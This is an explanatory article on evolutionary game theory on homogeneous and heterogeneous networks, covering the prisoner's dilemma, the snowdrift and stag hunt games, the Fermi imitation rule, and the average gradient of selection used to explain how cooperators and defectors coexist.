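# Coordination and coexistence of strategies on heterogeneous and homogeneous networks in evolutionary games

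## Games, networks and imitation

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread through a population when more successful individuals leave more offspring or attract more imitators. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it to biology in the 1970s, and economists and physicists took it up later. Many of its models place the population on a network, where each individual plays a game with the neighbours they are linked to and occasionally copies one of them, usually one who has earned more.

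The structure of a network can determine whether two strategies coexist or one takes over, even when the game, the payoffs and the way individuals copy each other stay the same. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) simulated the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other player does. They found that the two strategies coexisted lastingly when everyone had the same number of links, but one took over when a few individuals had far more links than the rest.

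Whether a population ends with one strategy or a mixture does not determine how much it cooperates. A mixture may contain 90 per cent cooperators or 10 per cent, and a population that settles on one strategy may well settle on defection.

### Four kinds of game

In most of these models an individual has one of two strategies. A cooperator (C) gives up some payoff to benefit the other player, and a defector (D) does not. Four payoffs define the game. Two cooperators get $R$ each (the reward), and two defectors get $P$ each (the punishment). When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets $T$ (the temptation) and the cooperator gets $S$ (the sucker's payoff).

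Suppose first that there is no network. The population is very large and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which theorists call a well-mixed population. If a fraction $x$ of it cooperates, a cooperator earns $xR + (1-x)S$ on average and a defector earns $xT + (1-x)P$. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978, makes the fraction of cooperators grow or shrink in proportion to the difference between the two:

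$$x' = x(1-x)\,[\,x(R-T) + (1-x)(S-P)\,]$$

Here $x'$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. The factor $x(1-x)$ is zero when either strategy is absent, because nobody is then left to reproduce it or to serve as a model for it. So $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ are always resting points. A third resting point exists where the bracket is zero and the two strategies earn the same:

$$x^* = \frac{P-S}{R-S-T+P}$$

This value lies between 0 and 1 only if $R-T$ and $S-P$ have opposite signs. The difference $R-T$ is how much more a cooperator earns than a defector against a cooperator, and $S-P$ is how much more it earns against a defector. The signs of these two differences define four kinds of game.

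| Among cooperators | Among defectors | What happens | Usual example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R > T$ | $S > P$ | Cooperators take over from any mixed start | Harmony game |
| $R < T$ | $S < P$ | Defectors take over from any mixed start | Prisoner's dilemma |
| $R < T$ | $S > P$ | Coexistence: the population moves towards $x^*$ | Snowdrift game |
| $R > T$ | $S < P$ | Coordination: the population moves away from $x^*$ | Stag hunt |

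The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift, who can each shovel or stay in the car. Getting home adds 4 to each driver's payoff, and clearing the road subtracts 2, split equally if both shovel. Two shovellers therefore get 3 each, a lone shoveller gets 2, a driver who lets the other do it gets 4, and both get nothing if neither shovels. The best reply is to do the opposite of the other driver. In a population, shovelling gives a higher payoff than staying in the car only when fewer than 2/3 of people shovel, so the fraction of cooperators returns to $x^* = 2/3$ from either side.

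In the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) uses a version in which two stag hunters get 3 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. Each player's best reply is to do what the other does. The resting point $x^* = 1/2$ is a threshold. If more than half the population hunts stag at the start, everyone ends up hunting stag, and if less than half does, everyone ends up hunting hare.

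Neither dynamic inherently favours cooperation. In a second stag hunt in the same review, the payoffs are $R = 5$, $S = 0$, $T = 3$ and $P = 4$, and the threshold rises to 2/3, so a population that begins with 60 per cent stag hunters ends up hunting only hares, although everyone would earn more if they all hunted stag. Cooperators can also be scarce under coexistence. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, work through a snowdrift game whose stable mixture contains only about 19 per cent cooperators.

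### The prisoner's dilemma in a well-mixed population

The prisoner's dilemma has $T > R > P > S$. Pinheiro and colleagues reduce it to a single parameter $B > 1$ by setting $T = B$, $R = 1$, $P = 0$ and $S = 1 - B$. A cooperator then gives up $B - 1$ so that the other player gains $B$. With $B = 1.25$, the cooperator gives up 0.25 and the other player gains 1.25, five times as much. With $B = 2$, the other player gains only twice what the cooperator gives up, so a larger $B$ makes the dilemma harsher.

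Take $B = 1.25$. Against a cooperator, a cooperator earns 1 and a defector earns 1.25. Against a defector, a cooperator earns −0.25 and a defector earns 0. The cooperator is 0.25 behind in both cases, so the bracket in the replicator equation equals −0.25 at every value of $x$, and

$$x' = -0.25\,x(1-x).$$

There is no third resting point because the denominator of $x^*$ is zero. A population that starts with half cooperators has fewer than 1 per cent after 20 units of time, and the decline continues until none are left. Everyone then earns 0, whereas everyone would earn 1 under full cooperation.

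The well-mixed result is the baseline for results on networks because it is so clear and so unfavorable to cooperators. Roca and colleagues note that the replicator equation assumes an infinite population, random meetings, no mutation, and change in proportion to payoff differences. A network removes the assumption of random meetings.

### Networks

A network consists of nodes, here individuals, and the links between them. An individual's degree is the number of links they have. Degrees are the same or nearly the same throughout a homogeneous network and vary widely in a heterogeneous one.

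The simplest homogeneous network is the lattice, a regular grid. On a square lattice each individual usually has four neighbours, or eight if diagonals are included. Lattices contain many short loops, such as the four links around a single square. A random regular graph also gives every individual the same degree, but its links do not depend on position. Modellers make one by starting from a lattice and repeatedly swapping the ends of two randomly chosen links, which leaves every degree unchanged. In a large random regular graph short loops are rare, so the network around any individual looks like a branching tree, which makes the mathematics easier.

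The usual example of a heterogeneous network is the Barabási-Albert network. It begins with a few connected individuals, and newcomers join one at a time, each making $m$ links to individuals already there. A newcomer links to each individual with probability proportional to that individual's degree. The share of individuals with degree $k$ ends up falling roughly as $1/k^3$, slowly enough that a few individuals, called hubs, have far more links than average. Theorists call such networks scale-free. The average degree is close to $2m$, because every link has two ends. With 1,000 individuals and $m = 2$, the average is about 4, the same as on a square lattice, but about half the individuals have only two links while the largest hub typically has several dozen.

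In the standard set-up, each individual plays once with every neighbour, adds up the payoffs, and copies only from neighbours. Two cooperators can therefore earn different amounts, which cannot happen in an infinite well-mixed population. Suppose everyone has four links and $B = 1.25$. A cooperator with $n$ cooperating neighbours earns $1.25n - 1$, and a defector with $n$ cooperating neighbours earns $1.25n$. The defector earns 1 more if both have the same number of cooperating neighbours, but the numbers can differ. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 2.75, and if its fourth neighbour is a defector with no other cooperating neighbours, that defector earns only 1.25. The cooperator is ahead here, whereas in the well-mixed population cooperators earned less than defectors at every $x$.

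Payoffs vary much more when individuals have different numbers of links. A cooperator with 50 links earns 50 if all its neighbours cooperate and loses 12.5 if they all defect, while an individual with two links can earn at most 2.5.

Cooperators need lasting neighbours to build up the kind of local advantage in the example. Szabó and Fáth point out that if each player drew new partners at random every round, a large population would behave much like a well-mixed one, even if each player had only four partners at a time.

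### The Fermi rule

The remaining ingredient is a rule for copying. Many of the studies use the Fermi rule, which borrows its formula from statistical physics. At each step the model picks an individual $i$ at random, then picks one of $i$'s neighbours $j$ at random. If their total payoffs are $W_i$ and $W_j$, individual $i$ adopts the strategy of $j$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (W_j - W_i)}}$$

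When the payoffs are equal, $p$ is one half. It rises smoothly towards 1 as the neighbour's advantage grows and falls towards 0 as the neighbour does worse. It never reaches either value, so individuals sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less than they do.

The selection strength $\beta$ sets how much payoff differences affect imitation. In the example above, the cooperator's payoff was 1.5 higher than the defector's. If the defector is picked to update against that cooperator, it copies with probability 0.54 when $\beta = 0.1$, which is barely above chance. The probability rises to 0.82 when $\beta = 1$ and is practically 1 when $\beta = 10$. Szabó and Töke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, used an early version of the rule with a noise level $K = 1/\beta$, which they introduced to allow for irrational choices. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in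 *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, treated $1/\beta$ as a temperature, so that one formula covers the whole range from random drift at high temperature to strict imitation of the player with the higher payoff at low temperature.

In a large well-mixed population, the Fermi rule moves the fraction of cooperators $x$ in the same direction as the replicator equation at every $x$. The number of cooperators can change only when a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, and the one who earns more is more likely to be copied. The prisoner's dilemma therefore still ends in defection. Other copying rules mostly give the same result in well-mixed populations, but they can differ on networks, where Roca and colleagues found that the choice of rule can have a very large effect on the outcome.

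### What coexistence means in a finite population

The replicator equation allows a mixture of strategies to last for ever because it assumes an infinite population. In a finite population, whether simulated or real, a mixture cannot last for ever unless something reintroduces lost strategies. Imitation cannot do this, because once nobody defects, there is no defector to copy. Under imitation alone, a population that reaches full cooperation or full defection therefore stays there. Mutation, in which an individual occasionally switches strategy at random, would let it leave, but many of the models omit mutation, including the one that Pinheiro and colleagues used.

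Any state in which both strategies survive is temporary. On a connected network, at least one cooperator then has a defecting neighbour, and the Fermi rule gives each of the two some chance of copying the other. A run of copying in one direction long enough to eliminate one strategy may be extremely unlikely in any given period, but its probability is positive, so it eventually happens if updating continues indefinitely. The takeover of the whole population by one strategy is called fixation.

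Coexistence games are distinguished by how long they take to reach fixation. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note that where the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture, the average time to fixation grows exponentially with population size and also grows with the strength of selection. The snowdrift game with 19 per cent cooperators is an example. Roca and colleagues calculated that a population of 100 playing it is almost certain to end in full defection, but only after a very long time fluctuating around the mixture. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) covers the extreme case of infinitely strong selection, in which nobody copies an individual with a lower payoff. The population is then trapped at the mixture and never reaches fixation.

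In a finite population, coexistence means that a restoring pull keeps the strategies mixed for much longer than the observation time. Long duration alone is not enough, because when $\beta$ is close to zero, copying is nearly random and a large population can stay mixed for a long time because it drifts slowly, with no tendency to return to any particular value of $x$.

Averaging cooperation levels over many simulation runs can hide whether strategies coexist or one takes over. Roca and colleagues let 10,000 individuals update about 10,000 times each, took the fraction of cooperators over the last 1,000 rounds, and averaged it over 100 runs, which is a common method. But an average of 40 per cent cooperators can come from 100 runs that each hold a steady mixture, or from 40 runs that end in full cooperation and 60 that end in full defection. In the first case, the population is playing something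 like a snowdrift game; in the second, it may be playing something like a stag hunt.

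## How the population-wide game is measured

Pinheiro and colleagues measured whether the number of cooperators tends to rise or fall from each possible starting point, because an average level of cooperation does not distinguish a steady mixture of strategies from a takeover by one of them. A short formula gives this tendency in a well-mixed population, but for networks they had to estimate it from simulations.

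### The gradient of selection in a well-mixed population

Under the Fermi rule the number of cooperators changes by at most one per step. It rises by one if the model picks a defector to update (probability $1-x$), picks a cooperator for the comparison (probability $x$ in a large population), and the defector then copies. If cooperators earn $W_C$ and defectors earn $W_D$, the probability of a rise is

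$$Q^+(x) = x(1-x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(W_C-W_D)}}$$

The probability of a fall, $Q^-(x)$, is the same expression with the two payoffs swapped. The gradient of selection is the difference:

$$G(x) = Q^+(x) - Q^-(x) = x(1-x)\tanh\left(\frac{\beta}{2}(W_C-W_D)\right)$$

The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1 and has the same sign as its argument, so $G$ is positive where cooperators earn more and negative where they earn less.

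In the prisoner's dilemma with $B = 1.25$, a cooperator earns 0.25 less per game than a defector at every $x$. Suppose $\beta = 1$, payoffs are averages over games, and half the population cooperates. The number of cooperators rises in about 11 per cent of steps and falls in about 14 per cent, so $G$ is about −0.03. In a population of $N$ individuals, modellers count $N$ steps as one generation, because each individual then gets one chance to update on average. $G$ is therefore also the expected change in $x$ over a generation, which in this example is a fall of about three percentage points.

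For this game, $G$ is negative at every $x$ between 0 and 1. In a snowdrift game, $G$ changes from positive to negative as $x$ increases past the stable mixture. In a stag hunt, it changes from negative to positive as $x$ increases past the threshold. When $\beta$ is small, $\tanh z$ is close to $z$, so $G$ is approximately the right-hand side of the replicator equation multiplied by $\beta/2$.

### Why the fraction of cooperators is not enough on a network

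The formula requires all cooperators to have the same payoff, and likewise all defectors, but on a network each player's payoff depends on its neighbours. Two populations with the same number of cooperators can therefore have different chances of gaining or losing one, so $G(x)$ has no definite value without the cooperators' positions on the network.

For one particular arrangement the calculation is straightforward. Start with the probability that individual $i$ switches strategy if the model picks it to update. Individual $i$ has $k_i$ neighbours and chooses one at random, and only a neighbour $j$ with the other strategy can make it switch. So

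$$q_i = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(W_j-W_i)}}$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours whose strategy differs from $i$'s. A defector who switches adds a cooperator and a cooperator who switches removes one. Each individual has a chance of $1/N$ of being the one to update, so the gradient for this arrangement is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{defectors}} q_i - \sum_{\text{cooperators}} q_i\right)$$

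Six individuals in a ring, each with links to the two beside it, are enough to see how this works. Let three adjacent individuals cooperate, with $B = 1.25$ and $\beta = 1$. The cooperator in the middle earns 2, and the two at the ends of the block earn 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Among the defectors, the middle one earns 0 and the two next to cooperators earn 1.25. Only the four individuals at the two borders can switch. A border defector looks at its cooperating neighbour half the time and copies with probability $1/(1+e^{0.5}) = 0.378$, so $q = 0.189$. A border cooperator looks at its defecting neighbour half the time and copies with probability 0.622, so $q = 0.311$. The gradient is

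$$G = \frac{(0.189 + 0.189) - (0.311 + 0.311)}{6} \approx -0.04$$

Three cooperators can occupy the ring in 20 ways, which fall into three patterns.

| Pattern | Ways | Links between a cooperator and a defector | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cooperators in a row | 6 | 2 | −0.04 |
| A pair and a single | 12 | 4 | −0.21 |
| Cooperators and defectors alternating | 2 | 6 | −0.45 |

Half the ring cooperates in every row, yet $G$ differs by a factor of eleven between the first and the last. The average over all 20 arrangements of three cooperators is −0.19, but copying does not keep the arrangement random. On a ring, an individual can switch only at a border between the two strategies. The switch either moves that border or removes a stretch of one strategy, so new borders never appear. A population that starts from a random arrangement therefore ends up with a single block of cooperators, unless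 one strategy takes over first. Once there is a single block, the gradient is −0.04 whenever the population has three cooperators.

No arrangement on this ring gives a positive gradient. A cooperator next to a defector has at most one cooperating neighbour, and a defector next to a cooperator has at least one, so the defector's payoff is at least 0.5 higher. If each player has four links, the gradient can be positive, because a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours can have a much higher payoff than the defector next to it.

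If everyone has the same number of links $k$, the sums simplify. Each link between a cooperator and a defector contributes one term in each direction, and the two combine into

$$G = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{\text{C–D links}}\tanh\left(\frac{\beta}{2}(W_C-W_D)\right)$$

This is the well-mixed formula with separate payoffs for each link. Clustering therefore matters both because it reduces the number of links between the strategies and because it changes the payoffs of the individuals those links connect. When degrees vary, the two directions of imitation along a link no longer have equal weight. On average, a defector with two links looks at a neighbouring hub in half of its updates, while a hub with 50 links looks at that defector in one of every 50.

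### Averaging over simulated histories

A network of 1,000 individuals with 500 cooperators has more possible arrangements than anyone could list (the number has 300 digits). Averaging over all of them would be the wrong calculation anyway, because copying makes some arrangements far more likely than others. Pinheiro and colleagues therefore let simulations pick the arrangements. They ran the model many times, calculated $G$ from the actual arrangement at each step, and averaged the values that occurred at the same fraction of cooperators. They call the result the average gradient of selection, or AGoS:

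$$G^A(x) = \frac{1}{M_x}\sum_{\text{visits to } x} G$$

Here $M_x$ is the total number of times the runs were at the fraction $x$. The AGoS typically changes sign at two interior points. It goes from negative to positive at the lower point, $x_L$, so $x_L$ is an unstable threshold. It goes back to negative at the upper point, $x_R$, so $x_R$ is a stable mixture. On homogeneous networks, $x_L$ is close to 0 and the population spends most of its time near $x_R$. On Barabási-Albert networks, $x_R$ is close to 1 and the outcome depends on the threshold $x_L$.

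Every network in the 2012 study had 1,000 individuals and an average degree of 4. For each type of network, the study used 1,000 randomly generated networks and 20 million runs, which started from every possible fraction of cooperators. This gives about 20,000 runs per network, or about 20 for each starting number of cooperators if the runs were evenly spread. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, or 100 generations, so each individual had only about 100 chances to update.

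The study used different settings for the two types of network. For homogeneous networks, the main curves have $\beta = 1$, and the curves that follow the gradient over time have $B = 1.01$ and $\beta = 10$. For Barabási-Albert networks, $B$ is 1.15, 1.25 or 1.35 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Individuals on both types of network play a prisoner's dilemma, but on homogeneous networks the dilemma is much milder and selection is much stronger. The difference between the curves therefore does not come from the network alone, and isolating the network's effect would require holding $B$ and $\beta$ fixed.

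The published formula also differs from the one above in dividing by the total number of steps in all runs instead of the number of visits to $x$. Taken literally, this would shrink the curve wherever the population rarely goes, but it would not change the sign of the AGoS or the positions of $x_L$ and $x_R$. The plotted values suggest that the calculation did not use the total number of steps. They are in the thousandths and hundredths, and would be far smaller if it had, because a typical fraction out of 1,000 would receive only about a thousandth of all steps. A follow-up paper by the same three authors, which Pinheiro (2015) included in his doctoral thesis, *Characterization of Self-organization Processes in Complex Networks*, does divide by the number of visits.

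Pinheiro and colleagues calculated the AGoS in two versions. The time-independent version averages over all 100 generations, so it blends the early generations, which are unfavourable to cooperators, with the later ones. The time-dependent version, $G^A(x,t)$, uses only the 1,000 steps before a given generation and so shows how the curve changes. The runs begin with cooperators in random positions. Few of them have enough cooperating neighbours to do well, and the curve is negative everywhere, as in a well-mixed population. Over the following generations, successful individuals spread their strategy among their neighbours, and assortment, the tendency to have neighbours with the same strategy, builds up. The positive stretch between $x_L$ and $x_R$ appears only after assortment has built up. In the follow-up paper, with $B = 1.01$ and $\beta = 1$ on a homogeneous network, $x_R$ stopped moving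 after about the 25th generation, and the whole curve had settled by the 100th.

### The earlier method: arrangements built by hand

Three years earlier, the same group had plotted a gradient for networks in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009). For each fraction of cooperators, they generated 100,000 random arrangements on networks of 500 individuals with an average degree of 4, rather than taking arrangements from simulated histories. They required every individual to have at least one neighbour with the same strategy, a property they had seen in all their simulations. With $\beta = 10$, the gradient on scale-free networks was that of a coordination game, while on homogeneous networks defectors always had the advantage.

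This may not contradict the coexistence that the 2012 study found on homogeneous networks, because the games were different. In the 2009 version, each cooperator puts 1 into a common pot, which is multiplied by $F$ and split equally between the two players. This corresponds to $B = F/(2(F-1))$, so a larger $F$ makes the dilemma milder. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation under the Distributed Prisoner's Dilemma*, Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco plotted the gradient on regular networks for $F = 1.25$ ($B = 2.5$) and found it negative at every fraction of cooperators, whether they placed the cooperators at random or in clusters.

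No arrangement of players with four links each could have changed that result. A cooperator's lead over a neighbouring defector is largest when the cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and the defector has only one. The lead is then $4 - 2B$, which is negative for any $B$ above 2. At $B = 1.01$ the lead in the same position is 1.98, so cooperators can gain from clustering.

In his master's thesis, *The impact of diversity in the emergence of cooperation*, Pinheiro (2011) tested how much the placement of cooperators alone matters. He used networks of 1,000 individuals with $\beta = 10$, and set $B = 1.01$ on homogeneous random networks and $B = 1.25$ on Barabási-Albert networks. When he scattered the cooperators at random, the gradient was negative everywhere on both types of network. He then grew a cluster from one cooperator by repeatedly picking a random defector and turning it into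 a cooperator if it had a cooperating neighbour. With the same networks and payoffs, the gradient indicated coexistence on the homogeneous networks and coordination on the Barabási-Albert networks.

That result supports the explanation by assortment, since only the cooperators' positions had changed. It also shows the weakness of building arrangements by hand, because the modeller's choice can determine which game appears. Pinheiro's procedure always produces one connected cluster of cooperators, and he noted that real histories might produce many small clusters instead. Unlike the 2009 rule, his procedure guarantees every cooperator a neighbour of the same type but does not guarantee defectors one. Sampling from simulated histories removes the modeller's choice of arrangement and, unlike a fixed construction, can show how the gradient changes over time. However, it takes far more computing,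 and the result still depends on how the histories begin and how long they last.

### Checks and limits

Pinheiro and colleagues checked $x_R$ against the level of cooperation at which long simulations settle, using square lattices and homogeneous random networks with $B$ between 1 and 1.04. They started 10,000 runs with half the individuals cooperating, let each run for 10,000 generations, and averaged the level of cooperation over the next 500. The results were very close to the $x_R$ they had calculated from the 100 generations after the first 50. Some agreement was inevitable, since a population that hovers around a mixture must gain and lose cooperators about equally often. But a curve from the first 150 generations also predicted the level of cooperation after 10,000, which was not guaranteed. The caption gives $\beta = 0.1$, which may be a misprint, because the follow-up paper found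 no interior roots on homogeneous random networks at $B = 1.01$ for any $\beta$ below 0.3.

The check covers only networks where the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors. On Barabási-Albert networks, the runs end in full cooperation or full defection, so there is no steady mixture to compare with the curve.

The AGoS averages over many histories, so even an accurate one does not determine what a particular population will do next. At $x_L$ the average is zero, but some arrangements with that fraction of cooperators have a positive gradient and others have a negative one. Two populations can therefore have the same fraction of cooperators at the same time and move in opposite directions. Among the runs that Pinheiro and colleagues plotted for Barabási-Albert networks, two began with half the individuals cooperating and ended at opposite extremes.

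The gradient also does not measure the size of random fluctuations, because it is the difference between $Q^+$ and $Q^-$, while the size of the fluctuations depends on their sum. In a well-mixed population of 1,000 with half cooperating, chance alone typically moves $x$ by about 1.6 percentage points per generation. In the follow-up paper, the positive part of the AGoS on homogeneous networks is at most a few thousandths, or a few tenths of a percentage point per generation. Selection this weak can keep a population near a mixture only because it acts in the same direction over many generations.

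The curve also depends on which runs are sampled. Runs that have reached full cooperation or full defection no longer contribute to its interior, so the later time-dependent curves describe only populations that are still mixed. Some fractions of cooperators are also hard to reach. If populations rapidly leave a region with many cooperators, most observations there come from runs that started in it, soon after the random placement. The gradient for that region then mostly reflects arrangements that copying has not yet had time to change.

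Gradients of this kind are still used. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) plots one alongside simulated runs for populations in which the game itself can vary. In one comparison, the setting with the highest gradient at every fraction of cooperators also reached full cooperation soonest.

### Two roots and the many-person comparison

The shape of the AGoS shows that a network does not literally turn the prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game or a stag hunt. In a well-mixed population playing a two-person game with two strategies, the payoff difference is a straight line in $x$, so it can cross zero at most once. The AGoS on a homogeneous network crosses zero twice. It is negative near both ends because a lone cooperator always earns less than its neighbours and a lone defector always earns more, so if it is positive anywhere in between, it must cross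 zero at least twice. The follow-up paper reported four crossings on homogeneous networks when $\beta$ was above 50.

On a Barabási-Albert network, the upper crossing can merge with the end point. A lone defector with two links may have a cooperating hub as a neighbour, and the hub earns far more than the defector. The curve then looks much like that of an ordinary stag hunt.

Games with more than two players can have several interior roots, because the payoff difference in an $n$-player game can be a polynomial of degree $n-1$ in $x$, with up to $n-1$ roots. One example is a joint project that fails unless enough members of the group contribute. Contributing lowers an individual's payoff when contributors are rare, because the project fails anyway, and when they are very common, because the project succeeds without one more. Pinheiro and colleagues compare the dynamics on a network to a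 many-person game of this sort whose payoffs change over time, since $x_L$ and $x_R$ move as assortment builds up. They do not work out those payoffs, so the comparison describes the shape of the curve without explaining it.

Roca and colleagues describe a result by Ohtsuki and Nowak that, under very weak selection, a homogeneous random network behaves like a well-mixed population playing a two-person game with modified payoffs. The AGoS can then have at most one interior root.

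## Why homogeneous networks keep cooperators and defectors side by side

Homogeneous networks sustain cooperators only when the dilemma is mild. The reason lies in the links between cooperators and defectors, the only links where imitation can change a strategy.

### One link between a cooperator and a defector

Let everyone have $k$ links. A cooperator with $n_C$ cooperating neighbours earns $n_C B - k(B-1)$, and a defector with $n_D$ cooperating neighbours earns $n_D B$. The cooperator's lead over the defector is therefore

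$$W_C - W_D = B(n_C - n_D) - k(B-1)$$

With $k = 4$ and $B = 1.01$, the last term is only 0.04, so whichever of the two has more cooperating neighbours earns more. If they have the same number, the defector earns slightly more. The copying probabilities below are for $\beta = 10$.

| $n_C - n_D$ | Cooperator's lead | Chance that the defector copies the cooperator when it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | almost 1 |
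| 1 | 0.97 | almost 1 |
| 0 | −0.04 | 0.40 |
| −1 | −1.05 | almost 0 |

A link between a cooperator and a defector favours the defector, because it gives the defector one cooperating neighbour and the cooperator none. Suppose half the population cooperates, in random positions. Each of the two has three other neighbours, half of them cooperators on average, so the cooperator can expect 1.5 cooperating neighbours and the defector 2.5. The cooperator is ahead on only 11 per cent of such links, the two are almost level on 23 per cent, and the defector is well ahead on the other 66 per cent.

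The fraction of cooperators therefore falls at an initial rate of about 15 percentage points per generation, compared with about 5 in a well-mixed population where everyone plays four games with the same $B$ and $\beta$. Initially, the network is worse for cooperators than random mixing.

### How clusters form and why neither strategy takes over

Being copied raises a cooperator's payoff and lowers a defector's. When a defector copies a neighbouring cooperator, the cooperator's payoff from that link rises by $B$, from $1-B$ to 1. When a cooperator copies a neighbouring defector, the defector's payoff falls by $B$, because it has one fewer cooperator to exploit. The cooperators who survive the early decline are mostly those who happened to start with several cooperating neighbours, and more of their neighbours then become cooperators too.

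Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, describe a network as replacing the overall fraction of cooperators with the fraction in each player's own neighbourhood. They argue that this should matter little in the prisoner's dilemma, because defectors earn more than cooperators at every fraction. That is right if a cooperator and the defector it faces have the same fraction of cooperating neighbours. Cooperators can gain only where they have more cooperating neighbours than the defectors they face, and in a mild dilemma one more is enough.

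Small groups of cooperators show how this leads to a mixture. In a random regular graph with four links per node, short loops are so rare that no outsider is linked to two members of a small group. For a chain of one, two or three cooperators among defectors, with $B = 1.01$ and $\beta = 10$, the gradient formula gives the initial expected change in the number of cooperators per generation.

| Group | Expected change in the number of cooperators |
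|---|---|
| One alone | −1.0 |
| Two linked | −0.3 |
| Three in a row | +0.2 |

A lone cooperator soon disappears. In a row of three cooperators, the middle one has two cooperating neighbours and earns 1.98, while the defectors around it earn 1.01, so they tend to copy it. Longer rows grow faster.

A lone defector among cooperators earns 4.04 from its four neighbours, who earn 2.99 each, so it spreads. In a row of three defectors, the middle one has only two cooperating neighbours and earns 2.02, less than they do. It often switches to cooperation, which leaves two lone defectors that can each spread again. Small groups of defectors are therefore hard to eliminate, and large ones tend to break up.

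Cooperators among many defectors can grow from a small cluster, and defectors among many cooperators can grow from a single individual. Each strategy therefore does better when it is rarer, except when cooperators are too few to form a cluster. As clusters of cooperators spread and meet, the defectors between them gain cooperating neighbours. A defector with three or more cooperating neighbours earns at least as much as any cooperator next to it, because that cooperator has at most three cooperating neighbours. Cooperation stops growing at the stable mixture $x_R$.

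The threshold $x_L$ matters little because the smallest cluster that tends to grow has only about three members, or 0.3 per cent of a population of 1,000. Chance can still eliminate such a cluster, and three scattered cooperators would almost certainly disappear.

Raising $B$ increases a defector's advantage over a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours. At $B = 1.04$ the advantage is 0.16 instead of 0.04. A row of three defectors among cooperators now expands, and a row of four stays roughly the same size. Larger groups of defectors persist, so $x_R$ falls.

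No individual at a border can decide the outcome alone. When everyone has four links, a cooperator earns at most 4 and a defector at most $4B$. Each individual compares itself with a given neighbour in a quarter of its updates, and is itself chosen for comparison about once per generation on average. When one individual switches strategy, the payoffs of only its four neighbours change directly. Cooperators' gains at some borders offset their losses at others, which keeps a large population close to $x_R$.

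### Lattices and loops

On a square lattice the neighbours of a player's neighbours overlap, so the shape of the border between cooperators and defectors matters. Along a straight border, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and the defector opposite has one. With $B = 1.01$, the cooperator earns a payoff 1.98 higher, and the defector copies it almost every time it compares payoffs with it.

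The new cooperator now sticks out from the border, with one cooperating neighbour, and earns 0.97. The defectors on its left and right each touch two cooperators, the new one and one behind the border, and earn 2.02. With $\beta = 10$, the new cooperator switches back to defection with probability 0.65 when it updates, while each defector beside it switches to cooperation with probability 0.25. An advance therefore often fails, although cooperators win wherever the border is straight. Szabó and Fáth note that updating players one at a time in random order makes borders irregular, which favours defectors.

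In *Game theory and physics*, Hauert and Szabó (2005) compared networks on which everyone has four links. They found it surprising that cooperators did significantly better on random regular graphs than on square lattices. Square lattices with 3 per cent of their links rewired at random fell in between. The lattice's loops help to explain this result, although one might expect the lattice to help clusters hold together. The loops let a defector in a corner of the border touch two members of the same cluster, which is rare on a random regular graph.

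Triangles can help cooperators instead. Szabó and Fáth describe networks made of triangles that share single corners, so that each individual has four links. They use a weaker version of the dilemma, in which a cooperator facing a defector gets 0 instead of $1-B$, and the temptation to defect is $b$. Three cooperators in a triangle earn 2 each, and the defectors next to them earn $b$. One of these defectors copies a cooperator in the triangle. The other defector in its own triangle then has two cooperating neighbours and earns $2b$, while the cooperator at the shared corner now earns 3. If $b$ is below 3/2, this defector tends to switch as well, which completes a second triangle of cooperators. Both strategies persist because the chain of triangles stops growing when it reaches a defector that separates it from another branch.

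### The simulations of 2012

Pinheiro and colleagues found that, on random regular graphs, the AGoS was positive between a small $x_L$ and a larger $x_R$ for both values of $B$ they plotted, and that $x_R$ was lower for the larger $B$.

The share of time that populations spent at each fraction of cooperators, called the stationary distribution, peaked near $x_R$. The distribution covers only the long period before fixation, but its peak is good evidence that populations are pulled back toward $x_R$, since the runs started from every possible fraction of cooperators.

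With $B = 1.01$ and $\beta = 10$, two populations that began with half their members cooperating both lost cooperators at first, while the AGoS was still negative. Once assortment had produced the two roots, both populations moved towards $x_R$ and stayed near it. They therefore did not simply drift to the final level from their starting point.

Hauert and Szabó simulated the same game with larger populations, of 160,000 to a million individuals, using $\beta = 10$ and four links per individual. Their results give an idea of how high $x_R$ can be. As $B$ approached 1, the average payoff per game approached 0.635 on the square lattice and 0.654 on the random regular graph. The average payoff per game equals the fraction of cooperators, because a link between a cooperator and a defector yields $B + (1-B) = 1$ in total and a link between two cooperators yields 2. So even in the mildest dilemmas,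 only about 65 per cent of the population cooperated.

The two networks also differ in how cooperators disappear as $B$ rises. On the square lattice, clusters of cooperators move, split, merge and die out, much as disease outbreaks do. Near the extinction threshold, the fraction of cooperators is proportional to the 0.57 power of $B$'s distance from the threshold, so halving the distance cuts the fraction by about a third. On the random regular graph, the fraction falls linearly, so halving the distance halves it.

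Pinheiro and colleagues report that their description also holds for lattices and regular rings, and that the values of $x_R$ on these networks agree with the levels of cooperation in earlier studies. Their description cannot hold for a ring where each individual has only two neighbours, because defectors there have the advantage at every border. Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators can survive on rings where each individual has between 4 and about 64 neighbours, but the range of payoffs that allows this narrows as the number of neighbours grows.

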